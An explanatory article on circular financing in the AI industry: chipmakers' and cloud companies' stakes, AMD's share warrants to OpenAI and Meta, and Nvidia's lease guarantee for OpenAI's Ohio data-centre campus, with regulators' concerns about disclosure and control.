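# Circular financing between chipmakers and AI labs: reported revenue, control and disclosure

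## What is circular financing between chipmakers and AI labs?

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier funds or backs a customer that then buys the supplier's products, either directly or through other companies. In the AI industry, the suppliers are chipmakers and cloud companies, and the customers are mostly AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable models. The loop is the path by which a supplier's money or credit comes back to it as sales.

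The practice in its present form dates from the start of the AI boom. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Microsoft invested $10 billion in the company, which in return became a key customer of Microsoft's cloud services. According to DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), that deal became the model for later ones. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, invested billions in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which uses their cloud services and chips. Nvidia, whose chips most of the industry depends on, has since invested in both labs and the cloud companies that serve them.

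Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a post for the International Monetary Fund, reviewed 14 circular financing transactions since 2023. They found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. The $1.4 trillion is promised purchases, not money that suppliers have already received.

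### Who sells what to whom

Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI, and sell them mainly to companies that run data centres. The biggest buyers are the largest cloud companies, called hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, are smaller, more specialised cloud companies that buy AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent out access to them. Both kinds of cloud company sell compute, the capacity of AI chips to do calculations.

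Many of these companies rent their data centres. A landlord puts up the building, arranges power and cooling, and leases the site for many years to a cloud company or a lab. The lab needs compute to train a model and then to run it for users, who pay by subscription or by usage. Outside lenders (banks, bond funds, insurers and private credit funds) finance all of these businesses with loans against leases, contracts or the chips themselves.

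In an ordinary supply chain, money moves one way, from chatbot users to the lab, then to the cloud company, and then to the chipmaker and the landlord. Circular financing adds a payment or a promise in the opposite direction. This is easier to do because the roles overlap. Google designs chips, rents them out, builds its own models and owns part of Anthropic, a competing lab.

### Following a made-up $10 billion

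Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab. This figure is invented, and the proportions of spending vary considerably between real deals.

| Who spends | Passes along the loop | Leaks out of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | $10 billion to the lab, for shares | Nothing yet |
| Lab | $8 billion to a cloud company, for compute | $2 billion on salaries, data and offices |
| Cloud company | $5 billion to the chipmaker, for chips | $3 billion on rent, electricity, staff and interest |
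| Chipmaker, again | Free to invest what is left | $1.5 billion to the factories that make the chips |

The chipmaker has paid out $10 billion and received $5 billion back from chip sales. The chips cost $1.5 billion to make, so it has $6.5 billion less cash than it started with, and it owns part of a lab. So far in the example, this looks like a poor way to manufacture sales and gives little reason for concern.

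Borrowing can make the chipmaker's sales larger than its investment. A cloud company needs the chips before it can rent them out, so it usually borrows to buy them instead of waiting for the lab's payments. Suppose the lab signs a five-year take-or-pay contract, which commits it to paying $8 billion a year whether or not it uses the capacity. The chipmaker's investment covers the first year. The cloud company borrows $15 billion against the $40 billion contract and orders $20 billion of chips instead of $5 billion. The chipmaker has now sold twice what it invested. Three quarters of that revenue came from the lender, and repaying the loan depends on the lab finding another $32 billion over the next four years, from its users or from new investors.

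*Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) reports an estimate by NewStreet Research that each $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would bring it $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. The investment plan later lapsed, so the forecast cannot be tested. Kahn also reports that CoreWeave had by then bought at least 250,000 Nvidia chips for roughly $7.5 billion, while Nvidia held a stake in it worth about $3 billion. Kahn concludes that all the money Nvidia had invested had in essence come back as revenue. The totals are consistent with that conclusion, but they do not show whose money paid for which chips, because CoreWeave also had lenders and other shareholders.

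Tracing the dollars cannot answer the harder question of whether the chipmaker's investment increased demand for its chips. If another investor would have bought the lab's shares on the same terms, the lab would have rented the same compute and the chipmaker would have sold the same chips, so the investment added nothing to demand. If nobody else would have bought them on those terms, the chipmaker paid for its own sales. Company accounts cannot show which is true because they don't record what would have happened without the investment.

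The loop also works if the chipmaker puts in no cash. Instead of buying shares, it can promise the lender that the chips will still be worth some minimum amount when the loan ends. This lowers the lender's risk, so the cloud company gets its loan and orders the chips.

### The Federal Reserve's description

Support of that second kind is central to how the US Federal Reserve describes the subject. Its half-yearly Financial Stability Report, published on 13 November 2026, has a section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". None of the five previous editions had one, according to *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

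*美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, paraphrases the Federal Reserve's description of this financing. GPU makers often guarantee the residual value of chips that serve as collateral for loans, so that AI developers and computing companies can buy those chips. Under such a guarantee, the GPU maker promises to pay the shortfall if the chips prove worth less than an agreed minimum. The hyperscalers and chip designers behind these loans often also take equity stakes in the smaller companies, and the Fed describes this combination of credit support and shareholding as creating a circular dynamic.

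Leases have a similar effect. A landlord without a strong credit record can borrow to build if a company with excellent credit has signed a long lease on the site. According to the Fed, such arrangements let strong companies support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the strong companies. Fed staff concluded that the large companies could lose far more in a downturn than their recorded debts suggest. The staff's total for these commitments, more than $3 trillion across seven companies, includes many leases and orders that are not circular.

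In a speech on 16 November, Fed governor Michael Barr said that large cloud companies and GPU makers hold more than $100 billion of cumulative equity investments in language-model developers and cloud start-ups, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He said the recipients use the money to buy or rent chips and computing from those same investors. He added that the stakes are a fairly small part of the suppliers' balance sheets but essential funding for the recipients, which will eventually need to replace it with revenue from paying customers.

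### Vendor financing, circular financing and round-tripping

Commentators often conflate three practices. One is vendor financing, in which a seller gives a buyer credit or capital to help it buy. This is common and legal, and in the simplest case the buyer wants the goods for its own business and repays the seller from that business's earnings. The seller can still lose money. During the dot-com boom, telecoms equipment makers such as Nortel, Lucent and Cisco lent to their customers. According to Kahn, just before the crash of 2001 the top five makers had extended financing worth more than 123% of their combined earnings. When their customers failed, the lenders were left with the bad debt.

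Circular financing includes this simple kind of vendor financing as well as more complex arrangements. The seller may own part of the buyer, so it gains from the sale and again if the buyer's value rises. The money may also pass through a third company, which makes it harder to see that the seller helped fund the purchase.

Round-tripping, unlike circular financing, is a sham exchange without economic substance, which the parties make to inflate their reported results. Kahn gives the example of Global Crossing, a fibre-optic network company that paid other companies for services while they agreed to buy exactly the same value from it, often at the end of a quarter when it had a sales forecast to meet. Global Crossing went bankrupt, and its executives paid large legal settlements. A lab that rents chips with its supplier's money and trains a model on them is not round-tripping, because it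 is using real hardware for real work. But it might have bought less with anyone else's money. Few serious critics call these deals round-tripping, though some people defend the deals by pointing out that they are not.

Definitions of "circular" financing vary. Bloomberg Law's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) uses the term for deals in which a company invests in a business that then becomes a significant customer. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (2026) uses a broader definition. It was written by Frost, Kansal and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. They count an investment between two AI firms as circular if one supplied the other at any time between 2021 and 2025, so the investor can be the supplier, the customer or both. Nvidia, for example, is both a supplier to CoreWeave and a customer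 of it, because it sells CoreWeave chips and rents computing capacity from it.

Frost and colleagues matched investment records for 1,246 AI firms with data on who supplies whom, and found 972 investment relationships between AI firms. Of the deals, 16.1% by number and 46.4% by value were between firms that also traded with each other, and in 64% of cases the investor was the supplier. When a supplier joins a funding round with other investors, the method counts the whole round as circular, because the data do not show how much each investor put in. The true share of money coming from suppliers must therefore be lower than 46.4%, perhaps a lot lower. The method could also miss some circular financing. The investment data cover equity and debt, so a guarantee with no accompanying investment would presumably not appear.

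Suppliers have ordinary commercial reasons to finance their customers. Frost and colleagues point out that a supplier can monitor how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, which outside lenders cannot easily do, so it may be better placed to judge the risk. A supplier's backing also lowers the interest rates that other lenders charge the customer. Kahn reported in September 2025 that start-ups building data centres had often paid interest of up to 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft, and that Nvidia's support had brought OpenAI and CoreWeave close to the lower rates. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared Nvidia's support to parents co-signing a mortgage.

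### Five accounting words

Revenue is what a company earns by delivering goods or services, and the company records it on delivery, whether or not the customer has paid. An asset is something a company owns or controls that it expects to bring in money later. A liability is an obligation it already has, such as a loan. In the made-up example, the chipmaker reports $5 billion of revenue and lists its $10 billion of shares separately as an asset, so a reader who looks only at the sales figure won't see the investment.

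Fair value is the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale on the date of the accounts. Shares in a private lab do not trade on an exchange, so their owner has to estimate their fair value.

A guarantee is a promise to pay if somebody else does not, or if an asset falls short of an agreed value. The headline amount is the most the guarantor could have to pay. Nvidia's guarantee for a data-centre campus in Ohio, for instance, is worth up to $105 billion, but it pays out only if the tenant becomes insolvent or defaults (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *How to Read an AI Headline*). Such promises often do not appear as liabilities. Meta, which guaranteed the value of a campus in Louisiana, told investors that it had recorded no liability because it did not consider payment probable.

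### What regulators would want to know

Investors most often ask whether reported sales show independent demand. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, told DW that the deals make strategic sense and that genuine demand appears to support the wider investment cycle. He may well be right, but this would be easier to confirm if the deals were more fully disclosed. Kahn noted that many of Nvidia's investments are individually too small for the company to report as material, though together they may matter.

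Circular financing also raises the question of who controls the developers, even if every sale is sound. A lab may get its capital, chips and data centres from the same few companies. Barr's observation about size matters here because money that is minor to the supplier can be vital to the lab. A supplier can influence such a customer without owning a majority of its shares. Tax specialists told Bloomberg Law that growing interdependence could lead revenue agencies to consider whether the companies are related for tax purposes.

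It is also unclear how much of this financing regulators can see. In its June 2026 annual report, the BIS described chipmakers and hyperscalers taking stakes in labs that then commit to long-term purchases, according to Quartz (2026). In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), BIS staff wrote that the terms are "typically poorly disclosed" and that there is a risk of borrowers pledging the same asset more than once. To rule that out, a lender would need to know which chips secure which loan, and no company's published accounts are designed to list them.

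## How do suppliers exchange shares for chip and cloud purchases?

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about how suppliers and customers exchange shares, because listed companies file or announce their largest agreements. Most of these agreements are compute-for-equity deals, which tie shares in one party to purchases or supply of chips or cloud capacity. A chipmaker can buy shares in its customer, as Nvidia has done, or give the customer shares in itself, as AMD has promised to do. Cloud companies also buy shares in labs that commit to renting their computing. Each arrangement puts different risks on the two sides, and the announced amounts often include money that nobody has yet promised to pay.

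### Nvidia and OpenAI

On 22 September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, a document in which companies describe a deal they hope to sign later. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. The industry states the size of a deployment in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because power is easier to compare than the number of chips, which changes with each generation.

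The plan averaged $10 billion of investment per gigawatt. Based on NewStreet Research's estimate, Nvidia's money would have covered a little over a quarter of OpenAI's bill. OpenAI would have had to get the rest from its users, lenders or other investors.

Staging the investment would have protected Nvidia, because any delay to a data centre would have delayed Nvidia's payment too. It would also have tied Nvidia's investment to its own sales about as directly as a contract can.

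Nvidia listed the partnership among the highlights of its quarter when it published results in November 2025. In early December, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the companies still had not signed a definitive agreement. At the end of January 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the plan had stalled and that people inside Nvidia had doubts about it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, denied being unhappy with OpenAI and said the $100 billion had never been a commitment.

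On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a different investment, in which Nvidia would put in $30 billion as part of a funding round that also included Amazon and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. In March, Huang said a $100 billion investment was probably no longer on offer because OpenAI was expected to go public.

So the original plan could lapse without either company breaking a contract. It is less clear why they chose not to sign it. Huang's explanation is plausible, because a company about to list has less need for one supplier's money spread over many years. But it doesn't explain why the two companies failed to agree on terms for five months. The doubts that the *Journal* reported would explain that, and both explanations could be true.

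Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is a simpler share purchase. Nvidia paid the price that OpenAI and its investors had set for the round, which valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so it received less than 4% of the company. OpenAI said at the same time that it would use 5 gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's systems, 3 for running models and 2 for training them. The letter of intent would have made the investment wait for capacity, but the public terms of this purchase don't.

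Nvidia carries the risk that OpenAI's shares will fall in value. If they do, OpenAI does not have to return the money, whereas it would have to repay a loan. The shares also do not protect Nvidia if OpenAI later buys fewer chips than it planned.

Shares are only part of Nvidia's exposure to OpenAI. The Ohio campus that Nvidia has guaranteed for up to $105 billion is an OpenAI site, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*. The investment that replaced the $100 billion plan was much smaller, but with the guarantee, Nvidia could in the worst case lose more on OpenAI than the original plan would have cost.

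### How large Nvidia's investments have become

Nvidia put $58.1 billion into AI companies' shares in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). It spent nearly as much on these investments as on buying back its own shares. The OpenAI investment would account for about half of the $58.1 billion. An analyst told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" if the boom slowed, presumably because both its sales and the value of its investments would fall.

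Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter and $96.2 billion for the quarter before. Even if the companies that received the $58.1 billion had spent all of it on Nvidia chips, those purchases would have accounted for less than a third of that revenue. The companies may also have borrowed against the new capital and bought more.

Published figures for individual stakes may overstate what a supplier invested, because they may cover whole funding rounds. Fortune (2025), using figures from the data company PitchBook, described a $6.6 billion Nvidia investment in OpenAI in October and a $6 billion investment in Elon Musk's lab xAI in November. But $6.6 billion is also the total that OpenAI raised from Nvidia and several other investors in October 2024. The BIS researchers' 46.4% is an upper limit for the same reason.

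### Nvidia and Anthropic

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Fortune reported at the time that Anthropic, in turn, would buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and work with Nvidia on the design of chips and models.

In this deal, Nvidia pays Anthropic for shares, Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft pays Nvidia for chips. Microsoft can order the chips before Anthropic pays, or use chips it already has. Nvidia and Microsoft together are investing at most $15 billion in Anthropic, so Anthropic has to find at least half of the $30 billion it will spend on computing from other sources, and more if it uses any of the investment for salaries or other suppliers.

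The phrase "up to" leaves open what would oblige Nvidia and Microsoft to pay the full amounts. Nvidia announced the investment again in the highlights of its results for the following quarter, describing Anthropic as scaling its Claude models on Azure.

This deal bears on whether a supplier's investment creates demand. When Nvidia first announced the partnership, it said that Anthropic would run and scale on its infrastructure "for the first time". Anthropic had relied heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google, which were already its shareholders. The timing suggests that Nvidia's investment helped it win a customer from its rivals. If so, the deal may have shifted purchases to Nvidia without increasing the industry's total, because Anthropic might otherwise have rented more of Amazon's or Google's chips. It is also possible that Anthropic needed more computing than those two could supply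 and would have come to Nvidia anyway.

### AMD's warrant to OpenAI

AMD is Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors, but its quarterly revenue is less than an eighth of Nvidia's. It has offered its largest AI customers shares instead of cash. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report that US companies file after important events, sets out the terms AMD agreed with OpenAI on 5 October 2025.

AMD issued OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Companies often set a warrant's price near the market price, so the holder gains only if the shares rise. At one cent, OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for all 160 million shares and gain almost their entire value.

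OpenAI has to earn the shares in batches, as follows:

1. OpenAI committed itself to buying the first gigawatt of AMD's MI450 chips. It can buy them directly or through other companies, and the first batch of shares vests (becomes earned) after AMD delivers them.
2. Later batches vest as purchases grow. OpenAI can earn all 160 million only if it and the companies buying on its behalf purchase 6 gigawatts.
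3. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, which rise to $600 for the last batch, and the shares must meet performance thresholds.
4. Before OpenAI can use the right to buy any vested shares, it has to meet further technical and commercial conditions.

After 5 October 2030, OpenAI loses any shares that have not vested, as well as vested shares for which it has not met the remaining conditions. It also loses them if AMD ends the supply agreement for cause before then. The deadline gives OpenAI a reason to buy early, because it could lose shares if a data centre opens a year late. Even if OpenAI buys all 6 gigawatts, it will not get the last batch of shares if AMD's share price never reaches $600.

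OpenAI has committed to buying only one of the six gigawatts in its deal with AMD and can decide later whether to buy the other five. AMD bears the risk that it won't, but would keep the corresponding shares.

OpenAI can earn AMD shares on chips that another company buys. For example, a neocloud could borrow money to buy AMD chips and rent them to OpenAI under an arrangement that counts towards OpenAI's warrant for AMD shares. AMD would receive the revenue, OpenAI would earn the shares, and the neocloud would owe the debt. OpenAI would presumably have to share some of the benefit, perhaps by paying higher rent, but that would depend on its contract with the neocloud.

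OpenAI can use the warrant without paying cash. The contract lets it give up a few of the shares in place of the one-cent price, under this formula:

X = Y × (A − B) / A

Y is the number of shares OpenAI claims, A is the market price, B is the one-cent price and X is the number of shares it receives. At a market price of $484, OpenAI would give up about 3,300 of the 160 million shares and keep the rest.

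OpenAI can then sell the shares. AMD agreed to help register them for public sale, and OpenAI must give notice before it transfers 10 million or more, except for ordinary sales on the open market. OpenAI also may not knowingly sell to companies on a list that AMD has kept private. If OpenAI sold shares and spent the proceeds on more chips, AMD would receive new revenue without paying out any money of its own, because the cash would have come from the investors who bought the shares.

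#### Who pays for AMD's shares

AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost, because each new share reduces their percentage of the company. According to its text, the warrant is "a material inducement for OpenAI to enter into the Supply Agreement". AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat it as a sales discount or allowance for US tax purposes. Similarly, in accounting, a company generally has to subtract the value of shares it gives a customer from its revenue.

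That wording is unusually direct evidence that a supplier's support influenced a purchase. It isn't proof, because lawyers routinely include such phrases and OpenAI might have accepted a smaller inducement. But it does make clear that AMD intended the shares to encourage the order.

The size of the discount is uncertain because AMD filed the warrant without the purchase agreement that would show the price of the chips. AMD also blacked out the number of shares that vest at each step, along with the technical and commercial conditions. If the shares vested evenly, OpenAI would earn about 27 million shares per gigawatt, but the real schedule may be quite different.

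The price targets shift some of the risk to OpenAI. If AMD's shares do badly, OpenAI gets fewer shares and each is worth less. AMD therefore gives its largest discount when its shares are doing best. A shareholder might reasonably accept this, because giving up a tenth of a company whose value has tripled is still a good result. However, investors' excitement about the orders can raise the share price well before the chips have earned any money.

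The stake could become large enough relative to OpenAI itself to bring the company under strict US rules for companies whose assets consist largely of investments. If OpenAI's lawyers could not rule this out, a clause would let it pass part of the warrant or some of the shares to outside investors. OpenAI may also have to notify antitrust authorities before it takes up the shares, and it has no vote and receives no dividends until it does.

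### AMD's warrant to Meta

On 23 February 2026 AMD gave Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models, a warrant of the same size at the same price. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026) again describes a binding order for the first gigawatt, full vesting at 6 gigawatts and share-price targets that rise to $600. Meta has until 23 February 2031 to exercise the warrant.

Meta's deal differs in small ways. The first batch of its warrant shares vests when AMD ships the first gigawatt, and purchases by other companies count only if they are for the sole benefit of Meta and its affiliates. More important, Meta already bought from AMD under a May 2023 agreement, which the two companies amended for this deal. Meta also has large advertising revenue and does not depend on suppliers to fund its computing, so it could plainly have paid for the chips without the warrant. AMD's shares are therefore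 better understood here as a discount than as financing.

The warrant could amount to a very large discount. If AMD's share price reached $600 and Meta bought all 6 gigawatts of chips, Meta's 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, almost as much as the chip deal itself, which could be worth up to $100 billion according to Fortune (2026). But AMD's shares traded at around $200 when the companies signed, so the price would have to triple. The discount at signing is better measured by the warrant's expected value, which was much lower. Investors seem to have liked the exchange at first, as AMD's shares rose more than 9% before the market opened that morning.

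In October 2026, AMD said it would invest $1 billion in an offering of Meta's shares, after Nvidia had said it would invest $3 billion (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). AMD would therefore own shares in Meta while Meta held a right to shares in AMD. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that Helios, AMD's system of chips assembled in racks, was by then running at Meta. The $1 billion is small for a company of Meta's size, and it would be hard to argue that Meta needed it to buy chips.

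### Where the warrants stand

Neither Meta nor OpenAI had earned any AMD shares by 26 September 2026, the end of AMD's third quarter, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). AMD had begun shipping the MI450 chips and recorded its first charge connected with the two warrants, a non-cash charge of $1.1 billion.

Under the full terms of their two warrants, OpenAI and Meta could buy 320 million AMD shares for $3.2 million. At AMD's closing price of about $484 on 3 November, those shares would have been worth roughly $155 billion. Together the two companies would own about 16% of AMD after it issued the new shares. These figures show what they could earn, not what they already have.

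AMD's share price passed $600, the highest of the targets, at one point in 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. Meta does not get the 160 million shares on that basis alone, because it would still have to buy 6 gigawatts of chips and meet the other conditions. AMD has not published the schedule that determines whether the price has to stay above $600 or only pass it briefly.

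### Cloud companies and the labs they invest in

A cloud company that invests in a lab can ask the lab to commit to buying its services. The investor usually pays for its shares at once or in a few stages, while the lab pays for computing over many years. Investors' rights to influence the lab vary by deal and do not depend only on the amount invested.

Microsoft and OpenAI have the oldest of the large arrangements. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts before other suppliers. Microsoft's stake came from earlier investments, so OpenAI's $250 billion commitment was not a simple exchange for new cash.

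OpenAI soon used its freedom to buy elsewhere. It signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business in November 2025 and added $100 billion of purchases over eight years in February 2026. Amazon agreed at the same time to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion paid first and the other $35 billion after OpenAI met certain conditions. The headline amounts add up to $138 billion of purchases and $50 billion of funding, but only $15 billion of the funding was unconditional.

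Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. It had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024, and in April 2026 it agreed to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic receives most of the new investment only if it reaches commercial milestones, so its commitment to buy computing is firmer than Amazon's commitment to invest.

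Google invests in Anthropic and supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Google would invest $10 billion in Anthropic, followed by another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. Anthropic had announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's own AI chips, worth tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI also rents capacity from Google, according to press reports from June 2025, but Google made no known investment in exchange. This suggests that labs short of computing capacity will buy from a cloud company that has not funded them.

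Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, design some of the chips they rent out. When Anthropic rents these chips, the two companies keep more of its payment than Microsoft keeps when it rents out chips it had to buy from Nvidia. The hypothetical example in which some of the money went to a separate chipmaker therefore fits Microsoft better than Google.

The cloud company spends early and recovers the money slowly. If the lab's commitment is a fixed dollar amount, the lab carries the risk that it will run out of money before it has paid. The rates in the contract determine who carries the risk of falling computing prices. If the rates are fixed, the lab would pay more than newer customers when prices fall. If they follow the market, the same dollars would buy the lab more computing, and the cloud company would earn less on each chip. The companies have published the totals but not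 the rates.

### The deals by instrument, amount and status

The amounts below come from companies or news reports on the dates shown. "Up to" means that part of the sum is conditional or optional.

| Supplier and customer | Instrument | Amount | Related purchases | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 | Staged purchase of OpenAI shares | Up to $100 billion | At least 10 gigawatts | Letter of intent; lapsed |
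| Nvidia and OpenAI, February 2026 | Purchase of OpenAI shares | $30 billion | 5 gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia systems | Invested in 2026 |
| Nvidia and Anthropic, November 2025 | Purchase of Anthropic shares | Up to $10 billion | Use of Nvidia systems, including through Azure | Announced; conditions for the full amount not public |
| Microsoft and Anthropic, November 2025 | Purchase of Anthropic shares | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion of Azure | Announced; conditions for the full amount not public |
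| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | Warrant for AMD shares | Up to 160 million shares at one cent | 6 gigawatts, of which 1 is binding | Signed; no shares vested by 26 September 2026 |
| AMD and Meta, February 2026 | Warrant for AMD shares | Up to 160 million shares at one cent | 6 gigawatts, of which 1 is binding | Signed; no shares vested by 26 September 2026 |
| AMD and Meta, October 2026 | Purchase of Meta shares | $1 billion | None stated | Announced |
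| Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 | Stake from earlier investments | Roughly 27% | Additional $250 billion of Azure | Signed |
| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | Purchase of OpenAI shares | $15 billion, then $35 billion | $100 billion over eight years, on top of $38 billion | Announced; the $35 billion was conditional |
| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | Purchase of Anthropic shares | $5 billion, then up to $20 billion, on top of $8 billion | More than $100 billion over ten years | Announced; the $20 billion was conditional |
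| Google and Anthropic, April 2026 | Purchase of Anthropic shares | $10 billion, then $30 billion | Up to a million Google chips, under an earlier agreement | Reported; the $30 billion was conditional |

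## How do lease guarantees and capacity backstops work?

In a lease guarantee, a supplier promises to cover a landlord's losses if a tenant stops paying for a data centre. In a capacity backstop, the supplier promises to pay for computing capacity that its customer cannot sell. Nvidia paid cash for $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, whereas its guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus covers up to three and a half times that amount and may never cost it anything.

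### Why a landlord wants a chipmaker's credit

A developer usually builds a data centre with borrowed money and repays the loan from the rent, so its lenders prefer a tenant with an investment-grade credit rating, meaning a rating agency considers it unlikely to default. OpenAI was still losing money in August 2026 and had no such rating, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). Investors valued the company at roughly $852 billion, but that does little to reassure lenders, because shareholders can accept a high chance of failure in return for a large gain, while lenders earn only interest however well the lab does.

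Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a post published alongside the Ohio deal, explains that the company supports labs and neoclouds because they are growing too quickly for their credit to keep up. Large cloud companies can sign long leases on their own credit, and Nvidia expects them to keep doing so.

Nvidia earned $59.7 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. If it guarantees a tenant's rent, the landlord can borrow more or at a lower interest rate. Each percentage point off the rate on a $10 billion loan saves the landlord $100 million a year, and the tenant may get part of the saving through lower rent.

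The Ohio landlord would not have signed the lease without Nvidia's guarantee. In the form of the contract attached to Nvidia's quarterly report of 26 August, the landlord agrees to the lease "if and only if Guarantor executes and delivers to Landlord this Guaranty". AMD's warrant, by contrast, was an inducement for OpenAI to buy. The lease condition is good evidence that a supplier's support made this particular project possible, but weaker evidence about total demand, since OpenAI might have found another site or another guarantor.

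### The parties in Ohio

Nvidia announced the guarantee on 17 August 2026 and filed a Form 8-K the same day. The landlord is SB Energy, a SoftBank-owned developer (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres at a former uranium enrichment site in Pike County. An OpenAI affiliate will rent them for 20 years, and its parent has guaranteed the affiliate's obligations as tenant.

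OpenAI will rent from SB Energy, in which it was already a shareholder. SoftBank also owns part of SB Energy, and Nvidia, the guarantor, agreed to invest $1.5 billion in it. Nvidia and SoftBank also own shares in OpenAI.

The guarantee covers about 4.25 gigawatts of IT load, the power that reaches the computing equipment, and Nvidia can choose to support roughly 3.8 gigawatts more. It backs the site, its electricity supply and the buildings, which the industry calls land, power and shell. OpenAI has to pay for the chips separately. Nvidia estimates that one generation of its systems at the site would bring it $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, so equipping the site once could cost more than the guarantee's $105 billion cap.

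That cap applies jointly to several guarantees. SB Energy will build in nine phases, and each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease it covers begins. Nvidia expects the first to begin in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. Nvidia does not have to cover a loss in value until the building meets the ready-for-service conditions. SB Energy therefore seems to carry most of the risk that construction runs late or never finishes, although Nvidia blacked out some of the terms for that period.

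### What happens if OpenAI stops paying

Two events can trigger the guarantee. OpenAI can become insolvent and default on a lease, or it can fail to make its payments. In either case the landlord must also have the right to end the lease and intend to use it. A single late payment would therefore not make Nvidia liable. The contract then sets out the following sequence:

1. SB Energy tells Nvidia about the default. Nvidia may make the payment for OpenAI and keep the lease alive, but it does not have to.
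2. If the default continues, SB Energy sends a formal notice. Nvidia gets a period in which to check the claim, and it pays certain costs in the meantime.
3. Nvidia chooses what to do with the site. It can take over the lease or name a company to do so, ask SB Energy to find a new tenant, have the property put up for sale, or let the lease end. It can also put off the choice for up to a year while it pays specified costs.
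4. If SB Energy recovers less than the guaranteed value, Nvidia pays the shortfall. If Nvidia has taken over the lease, it owes no shortfall and pays the lease costs instead.

Nvidia might want to take over the lease if another lab wanted the space, or if Nvidia wanted it for its own research. At the end of July, Nvidia had already committed $29 billion to renting cloud services for its own work.

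SB Energy must first draw on the tenant's security deposit and any payments from a reserve account to cover running costs. While it claims from Nvidia, it must also seek payment from the tenant's parent and insurers, and any money it collects from them reduces the maximum Nvidia can owe.

### How to calculate a payment

Nvidia's payment is the guaranteed minimum value of the site minus what the landlord recovers from a new lease or a sale. Suppose the guaranteed value is 100 when OpenAI defaults, and SB Energy finds a replacement tenant whose lease is worth 60. Nvidia pays 40, which brings the landlord's total back to 100. The table shows this made-up case with different numbers.

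| Situation | Guaranteed value | Recovered | Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tenant pays less than OpenAI did | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| A new tenant pays more | 100 | 110 | 0 |
| Nobody wants the site | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| OpenAI defaults after some years of paying rent | 70 | 60 | 10 |

If the new tenant pays more, Nvidia does not share in the gain, because the contract sets any negative result to zero. If SB Energy sells the site instead, it can deduct reasonable selling costs from the sale price, up to a limit. If the site sold for 60 and the sale cost 2 to arrange, Nvidia would owe 42.

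Nvidia has not published the schedule of actual guaranteed values or the exact formula. The $105 billion is the most that Nvidia could owe for lost value, and the schedule would show how quickly that maximum falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

News reports disagreed about what Nvidia had guaranteed. State of AI said in its headline that the guarantee covered OpenAI's rent, while Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, said it covered the value of the data centres and not the rent. Both are partly right, because unpaid rent can trigger the guarantee but the loss in the site's value determines most of the payment. Nvidia describes its support as limited to defined portions of the lease and power payments, plus a specified commitment on residual value.

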